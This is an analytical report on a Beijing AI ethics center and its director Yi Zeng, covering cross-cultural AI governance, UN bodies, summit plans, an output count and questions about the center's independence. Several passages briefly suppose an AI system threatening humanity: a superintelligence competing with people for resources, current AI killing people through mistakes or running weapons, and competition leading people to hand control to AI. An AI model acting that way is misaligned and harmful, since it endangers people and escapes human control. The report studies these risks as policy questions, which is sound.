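*Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020), by ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, makes the case for this kind of work, concentrating on relations between East Asia and the West. Three of the five authors were at Cambridge and two, including Zeng, were in Beijing. ChinUK lists the paper as a joint publication, so the credit belongs to ChinUK rather than to the center.

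The paper gives several reasons for countries to cooperate. Countries that are racing each other may invest too little in safety, and products such as search engines and self-driving cars have to work under many countries' rules. The paper describes mistrust as one of the biggest obstacles, especially between the United States and China. Several people at the 2019 workshop knew of meetings about China's progress in AI that had excluded Chinese participants.

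ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues argue that this mistrust comes more from misunderstanding, and less from fundamental disagreement, than people usually suppose. They say that common claims about irreconcilable Eastern and Western views on privacy, for example, often lack evidence and lump together very different traditions. The 2021 Beijing News survey gives them some support, since 87% of respondents opposed the use of facial recognition in commercial areas, which suggests that many people in China care about privacy.

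The authors think cooperation can work even where values do differ. Some matters don't need a common rule. For example, cultures may see the tradeoffs in health care differently, so each can set its own standards for medical AI. On other matters, people can agree on what to do without agreeing on why. One regulator might believe that a patient has a right to know how a hospital reached a diagnosis, and another that the hospital owes the explanation to the family. Both could require the hospital to record every diagnosis that AI helped to make.

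The paper recommends translating important documents, setting up exchange programs for researchers and developing joint research agendas. In 2021, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh acted on the translation advice by founding the series that reissued the facial recognition survey.

The evidence about misunderstanding is thin, though. The authors draw on the 2019 workshop, which was held under the Chatham House Rule, so participants could repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The authors acknowledge that the participants did not represent the full range of views in their regions. People who attend a two-day workshop on trust are also probably more hopeful about it than the officials who write export controls.

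### What better understanding cannot fix

Accurate information can increase mistrust as well as reduce it. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues list reactions to China's social credit system and the use of AI to track Uighur Muslims among the possible causes of mistrust. Foreign reports often wrongly described social credit as a single national score for every citizen, so a good translation of the rules might reassure people. A good translation of documents about tracking Uighurs would probably increase mistrust. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues also mention American uses of AI in immigration control and criminal justice, and the details might not reassure Chinese readers either.

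Governments can also understand each other perfectly and still compete. Suppose two governments are each deciding whether to build an automated weapon. Each gets 3 points if both hold back and 1 point if both build it. If only one builds it, that government gets 4 and the other gets 0. Building earns a government one extra point whatever the other does, so both build and end up with 1 point each instead of 3.

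Inspections could change this. Suppose inspectors have a probability p of catching a government that builds the weapon, and the penalty is 3 points. The average penalty for building is then 3p points. If p is above one third, this exceeds the one-point advantage, and both governments do better by holding back.

The 2020 paper says that military AI can benefit each country separately while making all of them less safe, and it calls for international agreement on it. But translations and exchange programs don't remove the incentive to build military AI. Scientists from both countries could probably help most by working out how to inspect AI weapons, which is difficult because much of an AI weapon is software.

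Some disagreements are also about who may set the rules. In *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026) examined Chinese official, military and academic writing. One of the defining principles they identify is a move away from universal ethics and toward frameworks based on national sovereignty. This need not prevent a treaty, since governments that insist on sovereignty still sign treaties that suit them, but it would make foreign inspectors harder to accept.

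Agreement on practice can also break down when a new case comes up. If a patient asks the hospital to hide an AI diagnosis from her family, the two regulators who agreed on keeping records may disagree about who can read those records. They would then have to discuss the values they had set aside. AI changes quickly, so new cases will be common.

The argument that not everything needs a worldwide rule has held up better. *Global, selective, or both?* (von Ingersleben-Seip and Mügge, 2026) argues for differentiated cooperation, against analysts who think only global cooperation can work. One risk is that governments will choose their existing allies for the selective part, which would do little for trust between China and the West.

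In Noema's *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, Ó hÉigeartaigh cites the Pugwash conferences as a precedent. American and Soviet scientists kept meeting at Pugwash throughout the Cold War, even though their governments distrusted each other. Such talks reduce risk only if someone in government also uses the ideas, and there is no public sign yet that this has happened with ChinUK's ideas.

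### Two networks run from Beijing

Zeng is the founding director of the AI for SDGs Cooperation Network and the Defense AI and Arms Control Network, according to *GC REAIM Commissioner*, a short HCSS profile of him.

No published membership list shows the size of the AI for SDGs network. Its executive committee includes Danit Gal, a Cambridge researcher and former UN technology adviser who also spoke at ChinUK's first workshop. The network co-organized the 2021 workshop and was one of the partners behind the center's climate principles.

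The AI for SDGs website also hosts the Think Tank's collection of projects and some smaller tools, which Zeng describes in his slides on capacity building. The Cultural Interactions Engine covers 897 cultural and 218 natural World Heritage sites. The Symbiosis Panorama shows connections between people, animals and plants. Its material on humans and ants includes the facts that people in Mexico eat ant eggs and that the scientist Auguste Forel considered ant societies a model for human ones. It is hard to see which UN goal this material advances.

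At least three of the ten endorsements of the climate principles came from organizations in which Zeng, the principles' lead author, held a post. The center lists all three as partners. They are the AI for SDGs network, the Tsinghua institute where he is chief scientist, and the Research Center for Brain-inspired Intelligence, where, according to a biography from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, he has been deputy director.

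The partners in Munich, Singapore, Hong Kong and South Africa look more independent, but the same people tend to reappear. For example, Christoph Lütge of Munich and Helen Meng of Hong Kong both commented on the climate principles in 2022 and are now members of AIR Net. A small circle makes it easy to start a project, but a new network drawn from it adds few new views.

The Defense AI and Arms Control Network dates from November 2022. Its organizers think that military AI is already here and partly unavoidable, so they want to limit the harm and guide its development. According to *Announcing Defense AI and Arms Control Network* (2022), the center maintains the network's website with Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. The two centers search for reports on military AI and arms control and update the collection daily. They don't endorse the reports, which remain the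 property of their publishers. The collection can save researchers time, but it is a modest product for an arms control network.

Experts can apply by email to join the network, but the announcement does not name any experts. The network's only known document is its draft principles on military AI, which it promised to keep updating "with the consensus of the experts." A defense ministry would want to know whether those experts include military officers or weapons engineers before giving their consensus much weight.

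### UNESCO, the WHO and the UN

UNESCO's director-general appointed Zeng as one of the 24 experts who drafted its recommendation on AI ethics. The center says he later represented China in the consultations between governments. Experts are supposed to offer their own judgment, but national representatives present their government's position, so any change Zeng requested during the consultations could have been Beijing's idea. All 193 member states agreed on the text at the end of 2021.

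The WHO published its guidance on AI in health on 28 June 2021, after two years of consultations by an expert group that included Zeng. He also served on the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI. Other members included James Manyika of Google and Carme Artigas, a former Spanish official, according to GZERO Media's *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a “global public good”*.

In 2024 the UN advisory body recommended an international scientific panel on AI and a regular policy dialogue between governments. The panel released a preliminary report in July 2026, and the first dialogue took place in Geneva, according to the World Internet Conference. Credit for both belongs to the whole advisory body and to the governments that adopted its ideas.

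The people who appointed Zeng to these groups valued his expertise, wanted a prominent Chinese scientist, or both, but his membership doesn't show which sentences he wrote. For example, one of the core values in UNESCO's recommendation is the flourishing of the environment and ecosystems. This fits Zeng's own principles, which extend concern beyond people, but any of the other 23 experts could have proposed it, and UNESCO already had a declaration on ethics and climate change.

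A better test would be to look for Zeng's most distinctive idea, that future AI could become a member of society with claims of its own. UNESCO's recommendation instead advises countries not to give AI systems legal personality, so either Zeng didn't press the idea there or he didn't persuade the others. To find smaller contributions, a researcher would need the successive drafts and the minutes of the meetings between them. Speeches, such as Zeng's 2023 address to the UN Security Council, are much easier to attribute.

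UNESCO's influence on the center is easier to document. The center cites the recommendation as part of the foundation for its climate principles, has added it to the LAIP database, and has made it the core of AI Governance Online. The center says these tools and the AI for SDGs Think Tank help put the recommendation into practice. But LAIP and the Think Tank are older than the recommendation, so the center is partly redescribing existing work.

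Zeng also sits on GC REAIM, an international commission on military AI, and is a senior fellow at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research. These posts let him discuss military AI with people who work on arms control, which the Defense AI network alone may not.

### A plan for the AI summits

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* is a policy memo by 30 authors, led by researchers at Oxford. It appeared on a preprint server in January 2026, but the authors wrote it before the Paris summit of February 2025, which they describe as upcoming. Their main recommendation is that the summits keep focusing on governing the most advanced AI, because no other international forum is dedicated to it.

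They propose two tracks. The first would deal with the risks and governance of advanced AI. Its members would be countries chosen by criteria such as AI capabilities, legal authority over leading developers or concentration of experts. Leading AI companies would also take part, possibly as observers. The second would bring in more countries to discuss how AI can serve the public.

The rest of the plan is about keeping the series going:

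- Summits would take place every year, with smaller meetings in between to check whether governments and companies had kept their promises.
- Countries in the advanced AI track would bid to host and vote on the bids two years ahead, with rotation between regions where possible.
- The previous, current and next hosts would plan the agenda together.
- A small permanent staff would carry knowledge over from one summit to the next.

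Under the division into tracks, a country with no large AI company and few experts would probably end up outside the advanced AI track, with no vote on who hosts and little say over the rules for systems that could harm its people. The memo's justification is that a smaller group can agree on difficult questions more easily. This exclusion fits awkwardly with AIR Net's emphasis on including the Global South. Zeng may not support the division, however, because the memo states that putting one's name on it does not imply agreement with every recommendation.

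Zeng was one of the 21 authors outside the main writing group, and the memo lists him under Beijing-AISI. The memo is therefore weak evidence of his views and no evidence of the center's. Governments have since moved away from the memo's main recommendation, as the turn toward economic benefits at Paris showed.

### The World Internet Conference report

Zeng chairs the AI committee of the World Internet Conference, an international organization founded in July 2022 and based in Beijing, and heads the committee's safety and governance program. The organization's initiators included GSMA, the trade association of mobile phone operators, and China's national computer emergency response center (China Daily, 2025). In April 2025, Zeng was in Hong Kong to present the program's report on AI and sustainable development (China Daily, 2025).

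Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led the program's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, which came out in November 2026. The World Internet Conference calls it the first in an annual series. All eleven members of the writing group, including Zeng and Lu, belong to organizations in Beijing. The longer list of experts and contributors includes people from Tencent, Alibaba, Huawei, the British Standards Institution and Smart Africa, but nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. This is a serious gap in a plan for international coordination, because those companies build the most capable models.

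The writers recommend joint action in five areas:

1. Safety tests should produce results that people in different countries can compare and review.
2. Outsiders should be able to check whether companies and governments keep their safety commitments.
3. Countries should report incidents to each other and respond together.
4. Governments should coordinate their rules for AI agents and for models that anyone can download.
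5. Countries with fewer resources should get access to testing tools, methods and case studies.

To find out how far countries have come, the writers assessed 24 of them on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August 2026. They then counted how many countries had fairly stable arrangements for each:

| Arrangement | Countries, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 |
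| Joining international bodies and sharing evaluation methods | 14 |
| Publishing safety information and recording commitments | 10 |
| Sharing risk information and holding exercises across borders | 7 |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | 6 |

Twice as many countries had good arrangements for joining international bodies as for sharing risk information. This finding usefully corrects GIAIS, which gave countries points for attending meetings and signing declarations. The figure for sharing risk information may be slightly too low, because governments often keep arrangements for sharing security information secret. Unlike the AGILE Index and GIAIS, the new assessment does not rank countries, and its writers warn against treating it as a ranking.

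Incident reporting would be a good test of the 2020 argument. Suppose an AI agent at a Brazilian bank deletes customer records because of a fault in a Chinese model. A German bank that uses the same model would want to know that day. The three countries could agree on a reporting form without sharing a theory of privacy, but the developer would have to admit the fault, which could drive away customers, and the governments would have to share a weakness that their spies might want to exploit. Better translation would help with the form, but it wouldn't change these incentives.

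The report also leaves out military AI. Its writers acknowledge that military AI is an important part of AI safety but say it falls outside their research focus. In 2020, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh had named it as an area where cooperation was particularly important. Leaving it out probably made it easier to include companies and institutions from many countries, but the report therefore does not cover one of the hardest cases for cooperation.

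The title page lists Zeng under Renmin University's Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence and Beijing-AISI. An earlier World Internet Conference report from the same program listed him under the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Beijing-AISI. ANSO still introduced him as the center's director in October 2025. If he has since moved to Renmin, the center may lose its link with Cambridge, because the partnership has moved with Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh from one organization to the next.

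## Present harms and catastrophic risk in the center's output

The center doesn't publish how it divides its time or money, so the best available measure of its attention is a count of its output. By that measure, it paid little attention to catastrophic risk in 2021 and 2022 and much more from 2023. It then paid less attention to climate, cultural exchange and cooperation in general, but no less to present harms.

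### Counting 41 posts, papers and indexes

The count starts with 30 posts on the center's website, dated from April 2019 to January 2025. It adds eight papers and sets of principles that the site lists but that have no post of their own. The last three items are the two AGILE Index reports and GIAIS, which carry the center's name. A post and the paper it announces count as one item. Documents that a government or WHO committee wrote count only if the center posted about them. The count leaves out a post that the center probably added between July and October 2026, when the site's older posts moved down one place.

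An item goes under present harms or catastrophic risk depending on what it is meant to prevent or, if it is a study, what it measures. Passing mentions don't count. General codes of AI ethics go under present harms because they are mostly rules for systems already in use. Codes that also include provisions for much more advanced AI go under "both."

| Period | Present harms | Catastrophic risk | Both | Neither | Total |
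|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 to 2020 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| 2021 to 2022 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 15 |
| 2023 to July 2025 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 14 |

These are the items behind the numbers:

| Period | Kind | Items |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 to 2020 | Present harms | Paper on responsible facial recognition; facial recognition survey; principles on AI for children |
| | Catastrophic risk | Paper on COVID-19 and the long-term safety of AGI |
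| | Both | Harmonious AI Principles; LAIP; Beijing AI Principles |
| | Neither | Plan for ChinUK; ChinUK's launch; AI against COVID-19; AI for the SDGs; barriers to cross-cultural cooperation |
| 2021 to 2022 | Present harms | China's ethical norms for AI; UNESCO's recommendation; WHO guidance; metaverse paper |
| | Both | Defense AI network; military AI principles |
| | Neither | Essay on global cooperation; brain-computer interfaces; 2021 workshop; China's opinion on science ethics; essay on that opinion; theory-of-mind agent; climate principles; partners' comments on them; biodiversity principles |
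| 2023 to July 2025 | Present harms | Digital technology principles; AGILE Index 2024; AGILE Index 2025 |
| | Catastrophic risk | Symbiosis principles; strong AI survey; essay on avoiding catastrophic risks |
| | Both | Pause letter survey; Security Council address; essay on a global network; essay on safety and capacity-building; post on the "AI safety process"; GIAIS |
| | Neither | 2022 workshop; China's capacity-building plan |

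Catastrophic risk features in 2 of the center's 15 items from 2021 and 2022, and in 9 of the 14 since. Present harms feature in 6 of the earlier items and 9 of the later ones. Six of the nine later items on catastrophic risk date from January to July 2023, when ChatGPT was new and scientists were signing open letters about AI. The center's interest predates those letters, since it had collected the answers to its strong AI survey in 2021.

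Several items could reasonably be classified differently. The symbiosis principles could count as "neither" because they are about living with AGI more than about preventing disaster. *The AI Safety Process* (2025) could go under "present harms," since it calls for a lasting international effort on AI safety, a term that covers anything from unsafe products to extinction. The metaverse paper is mainly about privacy and mental health, but it could count as "both" because it briefly warns of existential risk from digital copies of people. With these three changes, catastrophic risk would feature in 3 of the 15 earlier items and 7 of the 14 later ones, a smaller but still clear rise.

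A bigger problem is that the count gives a workshop notice the same weight as an index covering 40 countries. Zeng could write an essay in a few days, while the AGILE Index took a team of researchers many months. None of the five projects the center describes on its site is specifically about catastrophic risk. The center has therefore mostly written about catastrophe in essays and surveys, and put more of its sustained work into ordinary governance. GIAIS is the main exception, but only one of its six pillars is about existential risk.

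### Two ways AI could end humanity

Zeng's fullest statement under the center's name is *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI*. Global Times published it on 4 June 2023, and the center posted it the next day. In it, Zeng defends the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk, which compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He thinks the comparison is fair because all three are hard to predict, affect everyone and can kill huge numbers of people.

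Zeng describes two ways that AI could threaten human survival. In the first, a superintelligence might regard people as people regard ants, and compete with them for resources. The second could come from current AI, which he considers a tool that processes information without understanding it. Because it doesn't know what death is, it wouldn't recognize that an action was about to kill people, and its operators might not notice in time. It could also inflame hatred between groups, run lethal weapons or help someone with bad intentions.

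Zeng finds this second, short-term danger "much more pressing." He is comparing two routes to extinction, and the essay doesn't rank either of them against present harms such as leaked face data or biased hiring.

The short-term route to catastrophe is missing some steps. A program's mistake can kill millions only if someone has connected the program to something that can kill that many people. If a government let software launch missiles when it detected an attack, the software could mistake a flock of birds on the radar for one. Software that understood death perfectly could make the same mistake, so the fatal error would be letting it launch missiles. Disinformation would require more steps, since people would have to believe it, go to war over it and then fight a war that almost nobody survived.

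In the essay, Zeng asks developers to release safety solutions and put AI through extreme stress tests, argues that the public has a right to know about the risks, and proposes a Global AI Safety Committee open to every country. Zeng doesn't specify whether the committee could inspect a laboratory or stop a training run, powers that would determine how much companies had to heed it.

### At the Security Council

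Six weeks later, on 18 July 2023, Zeng addressed the UN Security Council at its first meeting on AI, which Britain had convened. The other invited expert was Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Zeng offered his "personal view," according to the verbatim record, *9381st meeting* (2023). The next day the center posted its own copy of his remarks, titled *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023), and identified him as its director.

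Much of the speech was about what people should not let AI do:

- It should not decide who lives and who dies.
- It should not conduct negotiations between countries, because it could exploit deception and distrust.
- It should not pretend to be human. Zeng objected to chatbots that write "I think" when, in his view, there is no "I" in the model.
- It should not have the final decision on using nuclear weapons.

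He also wanted people to have effective control of every weapon that uses AI, and wanted governments to stop such weapons from spreading. These fairly practical requests address the missile example better than the June essay did.

He was more pessimistic about superintelligence. He told the Council that people have given it no practical reason to protect them, and that finding a solution may take decades. His group's early research suggested that people may have to change how they treat each other and other species. This is a short version of the center's theory of harmony, which he didn't have time to defend.

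Zeng asked the Council to consider a working group of experts on near-term and long-term challenges, since experts would agree more easily than diplomats. Glenn (2023), in *UN Security Council meeting on Artificial Intelligence on July 18, 2023*, wrote that Zeng wanted near-term and long-term strategies against extinction from superintelligence. This summary omits Zeng's warning to the Council that near-term AI could cause extinction too.

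A third proposal came eight days after the speech. In *Weaving a global network of AI governance* (2023), Zeng supported a new UN agency to connect the bodies already working on AI. He considered the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments, too closed to do this. The agency would deal with near-term risks as they arose and guide work on long-term ones. Countries would revise the detailed rules as they learned what worked.

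Zeng quoted three models for an international AI body that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had suggested: the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites; the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for flying; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews research. Zeng didn't choose among them, although governments would give up far more control to an inspector than to a reviewer. The scientific panel that the UN has since created most resembles the climate panel.

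### Do the two kinds of risk compete?

Zeng has long wanted people to work on near-term and long-term problems together. The center's list of talks includes one he gave in April 2021, "Near-term and Long-term Challenges for Creating Ethical AI." In an undated Future of Life Institute interview, *Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences*, he named the lack of long-term research on catastrophic risks as one of the lessons of COVID-19.

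How soon work on a danger needs to start depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the danger arrives. If making superintelligence safe takes 20 years and superintelligence is 15 years away, work that starts today will finish five years late. Work on a problem that is five years away and takes two years to fix can wait three years. So if Zeng was right in July 2023 that a solution may take decades, he was probably too quick in June to call the short-term danger more pressing.

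Critics of discussing long-term AI risks reply that time and money are limited, so research on superintelligence takes resources away from present problems such as software that rejects job applicants unfairly. Warnings about future machines may also suit companies that would rather not discuss their current products.

Tsinghua CISS, which helps run the Defense AI network's website, has published a geopolitical version of this complaint. The article argues that AI risk is "constructed" and that countries and companies gain or lose depending on which dangers everyone agrees to worry about. On this view, a focus on existential risk tends to favor American firms. Whether those firms benefit has no bearing on whether the risk is real, and the article doesn't dismiss the dangers. It still recommends solid technical research and practical safeguards.

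The opposite worry is that attention to present harms leaves too little for the gravest ones. People already hurt by AI can complain, sue and vote, while the victims of a future catastrophe can't yet. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Risk* also argues that competition pushes countries and companies to hurry and hand over control to AI systems. If that ended in extinction, nobody would be left to improve the rules.

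Much of the disagreement over whether to prioritize present harms or catastrophic risk is about how far to trust estimates that can't be checked. Some people compare the two by multiplying the change in risk by the number of lives at stake. With 8 billion people alive, a project that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average, which very few projects on present harms could match. But nobody can measure a change that small, and if the real figure were one in a billion, the project would save eight lives on average. Projects on present harms usually have smaller expected benefits, but people can check whether they achieved them.

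Some work helps with both present harms and catastrophic risk. Clark told the Security Council that there were no standards for testing the most advanced systems for discrimination, misuse or safety, and laboratories that learned to test for one would probably get better at testing for the others. But making face recognition more accurate for darker skin does not help control a superintelligence. Working on both "together" is a reasonable policy for a government with thousands of staff, but a center with sixteen people still has to decide who works on what, and Zeng gives no rule for that.

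His own emphasis seems to have shifted. In 2023 he called the risk from short-term AI nearly impossible to predict and control. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he was confident that repeated rounds of attack, defense and evaluation can deal with privacy leaks and disinformation. But he called superintelligence an unprecedented challenge and said that even a small mismatch with human values could be disastrous.

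His optimism about privacy is only partly justified. Attacking a database to find and fix its weaknesses can keep thieves out, but it doesn't stop a company or police force from deliberately collecting too much data.

### Whether catastrophe moved to the sister bodies

The center's name is missing from most of the group's recent work on catastrophic risk, including the theory of super co-alignment, the 2026 tests of language models and the World Internet Conference report. Zeng's slides on safety "redlines" give contact details for the Center for Long-term AI. An obvious explanation is that the sister bodies took over the work on catastrophic risk, leaving the center to work on ethics.

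The center has posted only three known items since October 2023, and none is about present harms alone. Two deal with both present harms and catastrophic risk, and the third promotes a Chinese government plan. The center's "About" page still describes its work as covering "AI Risks, Safety, Ethics, and Governance."

The order of names on the two 2025 indexes is also the opposite of what one would expect if the center had given up work on catastrophic risk for ethics. Zeng signed the foreword of the *Global Index for AI Safety*, which has a pillar on existential risk, for the center first and then for two sister bodies. Five months later, Zeng and colleagues listed the center last of the four publishers of the AGILE Index, which is mostly about ordinary governance.

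The sister bodies also work on present harms, for example in their language model tests. It is more likely that Zeng's work as a whole, on both ethics and catastrophic risk, moved from the center to the newer organizations.

Sorting the sister bodies' publications by the same rule would be a good test of whether they and the center divide the work. It would show a division if nearly all of their publications were about catastrophe while the center published new work on privacy and bias. Grant records would be better evidence, because they would show which organization was paid to study what. A second edition of GIAIS without the center's name would be weaker evidence, since the names on these covers change without explanation.

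### Face data at the host institute

The Institute of Automation has worked for many years on biometrics, the recognition of people by their bodies or movements. Its researchers built CASIA-WebFace, a collection of nearly half a million photographs from the web of about 10,000 people. They also built CASIA-B, a set of videos for recognizing people by how they walk. Laboratories around the world have used both.

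An ethics center at the same institute is well placed to ask whether the people in those collections agreed to be included, but none of the 41 items is mainly about the institute's own biometric work. Two items, from 2019 and 2020, are about facial recognition. None of the 29 items since then is mainly about it, although the technology is still in use.

The group made specific criticisms of Chinese companies and universities, but not of the Chinese police. Its 2019 paper named two companies and a university, but the police force whose errors it discussed was in Wales.

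State surveillance comes up occasionally. The paper on cross-cultural cooperation that the center posted in 2020 mentions the tracking of Uighur Muslims as a possible cause of mistrust. In his Future of Life Institute interview, Zeng said that some of the health surveillance set up for COVID-19 might be worth keeping, but not to the point of harming privacy, human agency or human rights. He didn't say where that limit lies or who should enforce it.

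Zeng discussed neither privacy nor surveillance at the Security Council meeting, although other speakers on the same subject did. Guterres relayed the UN human rights chief's alarm about "new levels of authoritarian surveillance." The United States warned against using AI to censor or repress people, according to the South China Morning Post's *China says AI should not become ‘runaway horse’*. China's ambassador mentioned data privacy.

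Zeng had only a few minutes to speak at a meeting about peace and security, which is a good defense of his speech but a weaker one of seven years of publications.

The gap may exist because Zeng thinks other subjects matter more, or because he raises surveillance in private. He may also be cautious, since a professor at a state academy who criticized the police could lose much more than his counterpart in Cambridge. The publications can't show which explanation is right.

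Catastrophic risk is politically easier to discuss than present harms, because no official is to blame for a superintelligence that doesn't exist. The topic also has official approval, since China's 2019 principles provide for continued research into future risks from increasingly advanced AI, as translated in DigiChina's *Chinese Expert Group Offers ‘Governance Principles’ for ‘Responsible AI’*. Zeng's warnings about extinction may be sincere, but they are therefore weak evidence that he could speak as freely about surveillance cameras.

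### How independent the center is

The state owns the host institute and pays for much of the research. Zeng sits on the national AI governance committee and, according to RAI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng*, on an AI ethics sub-committee. Four of the center's 30 posts present or praise Chinese government documents.

On 3 September 2024, Zeng told a seminar in Beijing that preventing AI risks is not about countries competing for influence, as China Daily's *Zeng Yi* (2024) reported. On 26 September the center posted *Artificial Intelligence Capacity-Building Action Plan For Good and For All* (2024), which supported a plan that China's foreign minister had just presented at the UN. It described the minister's proposed "Group of Friends" as a key part of the UN's own effort. This support is awkward given Zeng's earlier statement, because such a group brings China influence, whatever else it does.

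The plan may still be good. Many poorer countries do lack the necessary hardware and software, as stated in the Global Times version of the text. But an independent center would normally mention a drawback, such as the risk that countries come to depend on whoever supplies the equipment.

The center's defenders also have some good evidence that it is not a mouthpiece. Zeng signed the pause letter while Chinese companies were trying to catch up with OpenAI. GIAIS found that China, like every other country it covered, had no plan for existential risk. The first AGILE Index ranked the United States ahead of China. The center appears to have real freedom to discuss companies and catastrophic risk, but much less to discuss the police and foreign policy.

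Outsiders have mostly assessed individual outputs, not the center's independence. Because the center writes about both present harms and catastrophic risk, each could easily find the kind of danger it was looking for. TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles a step in the right direction* (2019) found the principles bland on the surface but thought they advanced the global discussion, though its full headline added that they were "still not enough." The World Economic Forum introduced the AGILE Index in a discussion of regulators who lack evidence about bias and misuse of data. ABBL's summary of GIAIS highlighted how unprepared countries are for existential risk.

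A study that reported error rates for one Chinese police camera system, like those the group quoted for Wales, would be much better evidence of independence than another set of principles. So would an audit of the institute's own face data. The audit could start with two questions from the 2019 paper: whether people in the collection can withdraw consent, and what happens to the models trained on their faces if they do.
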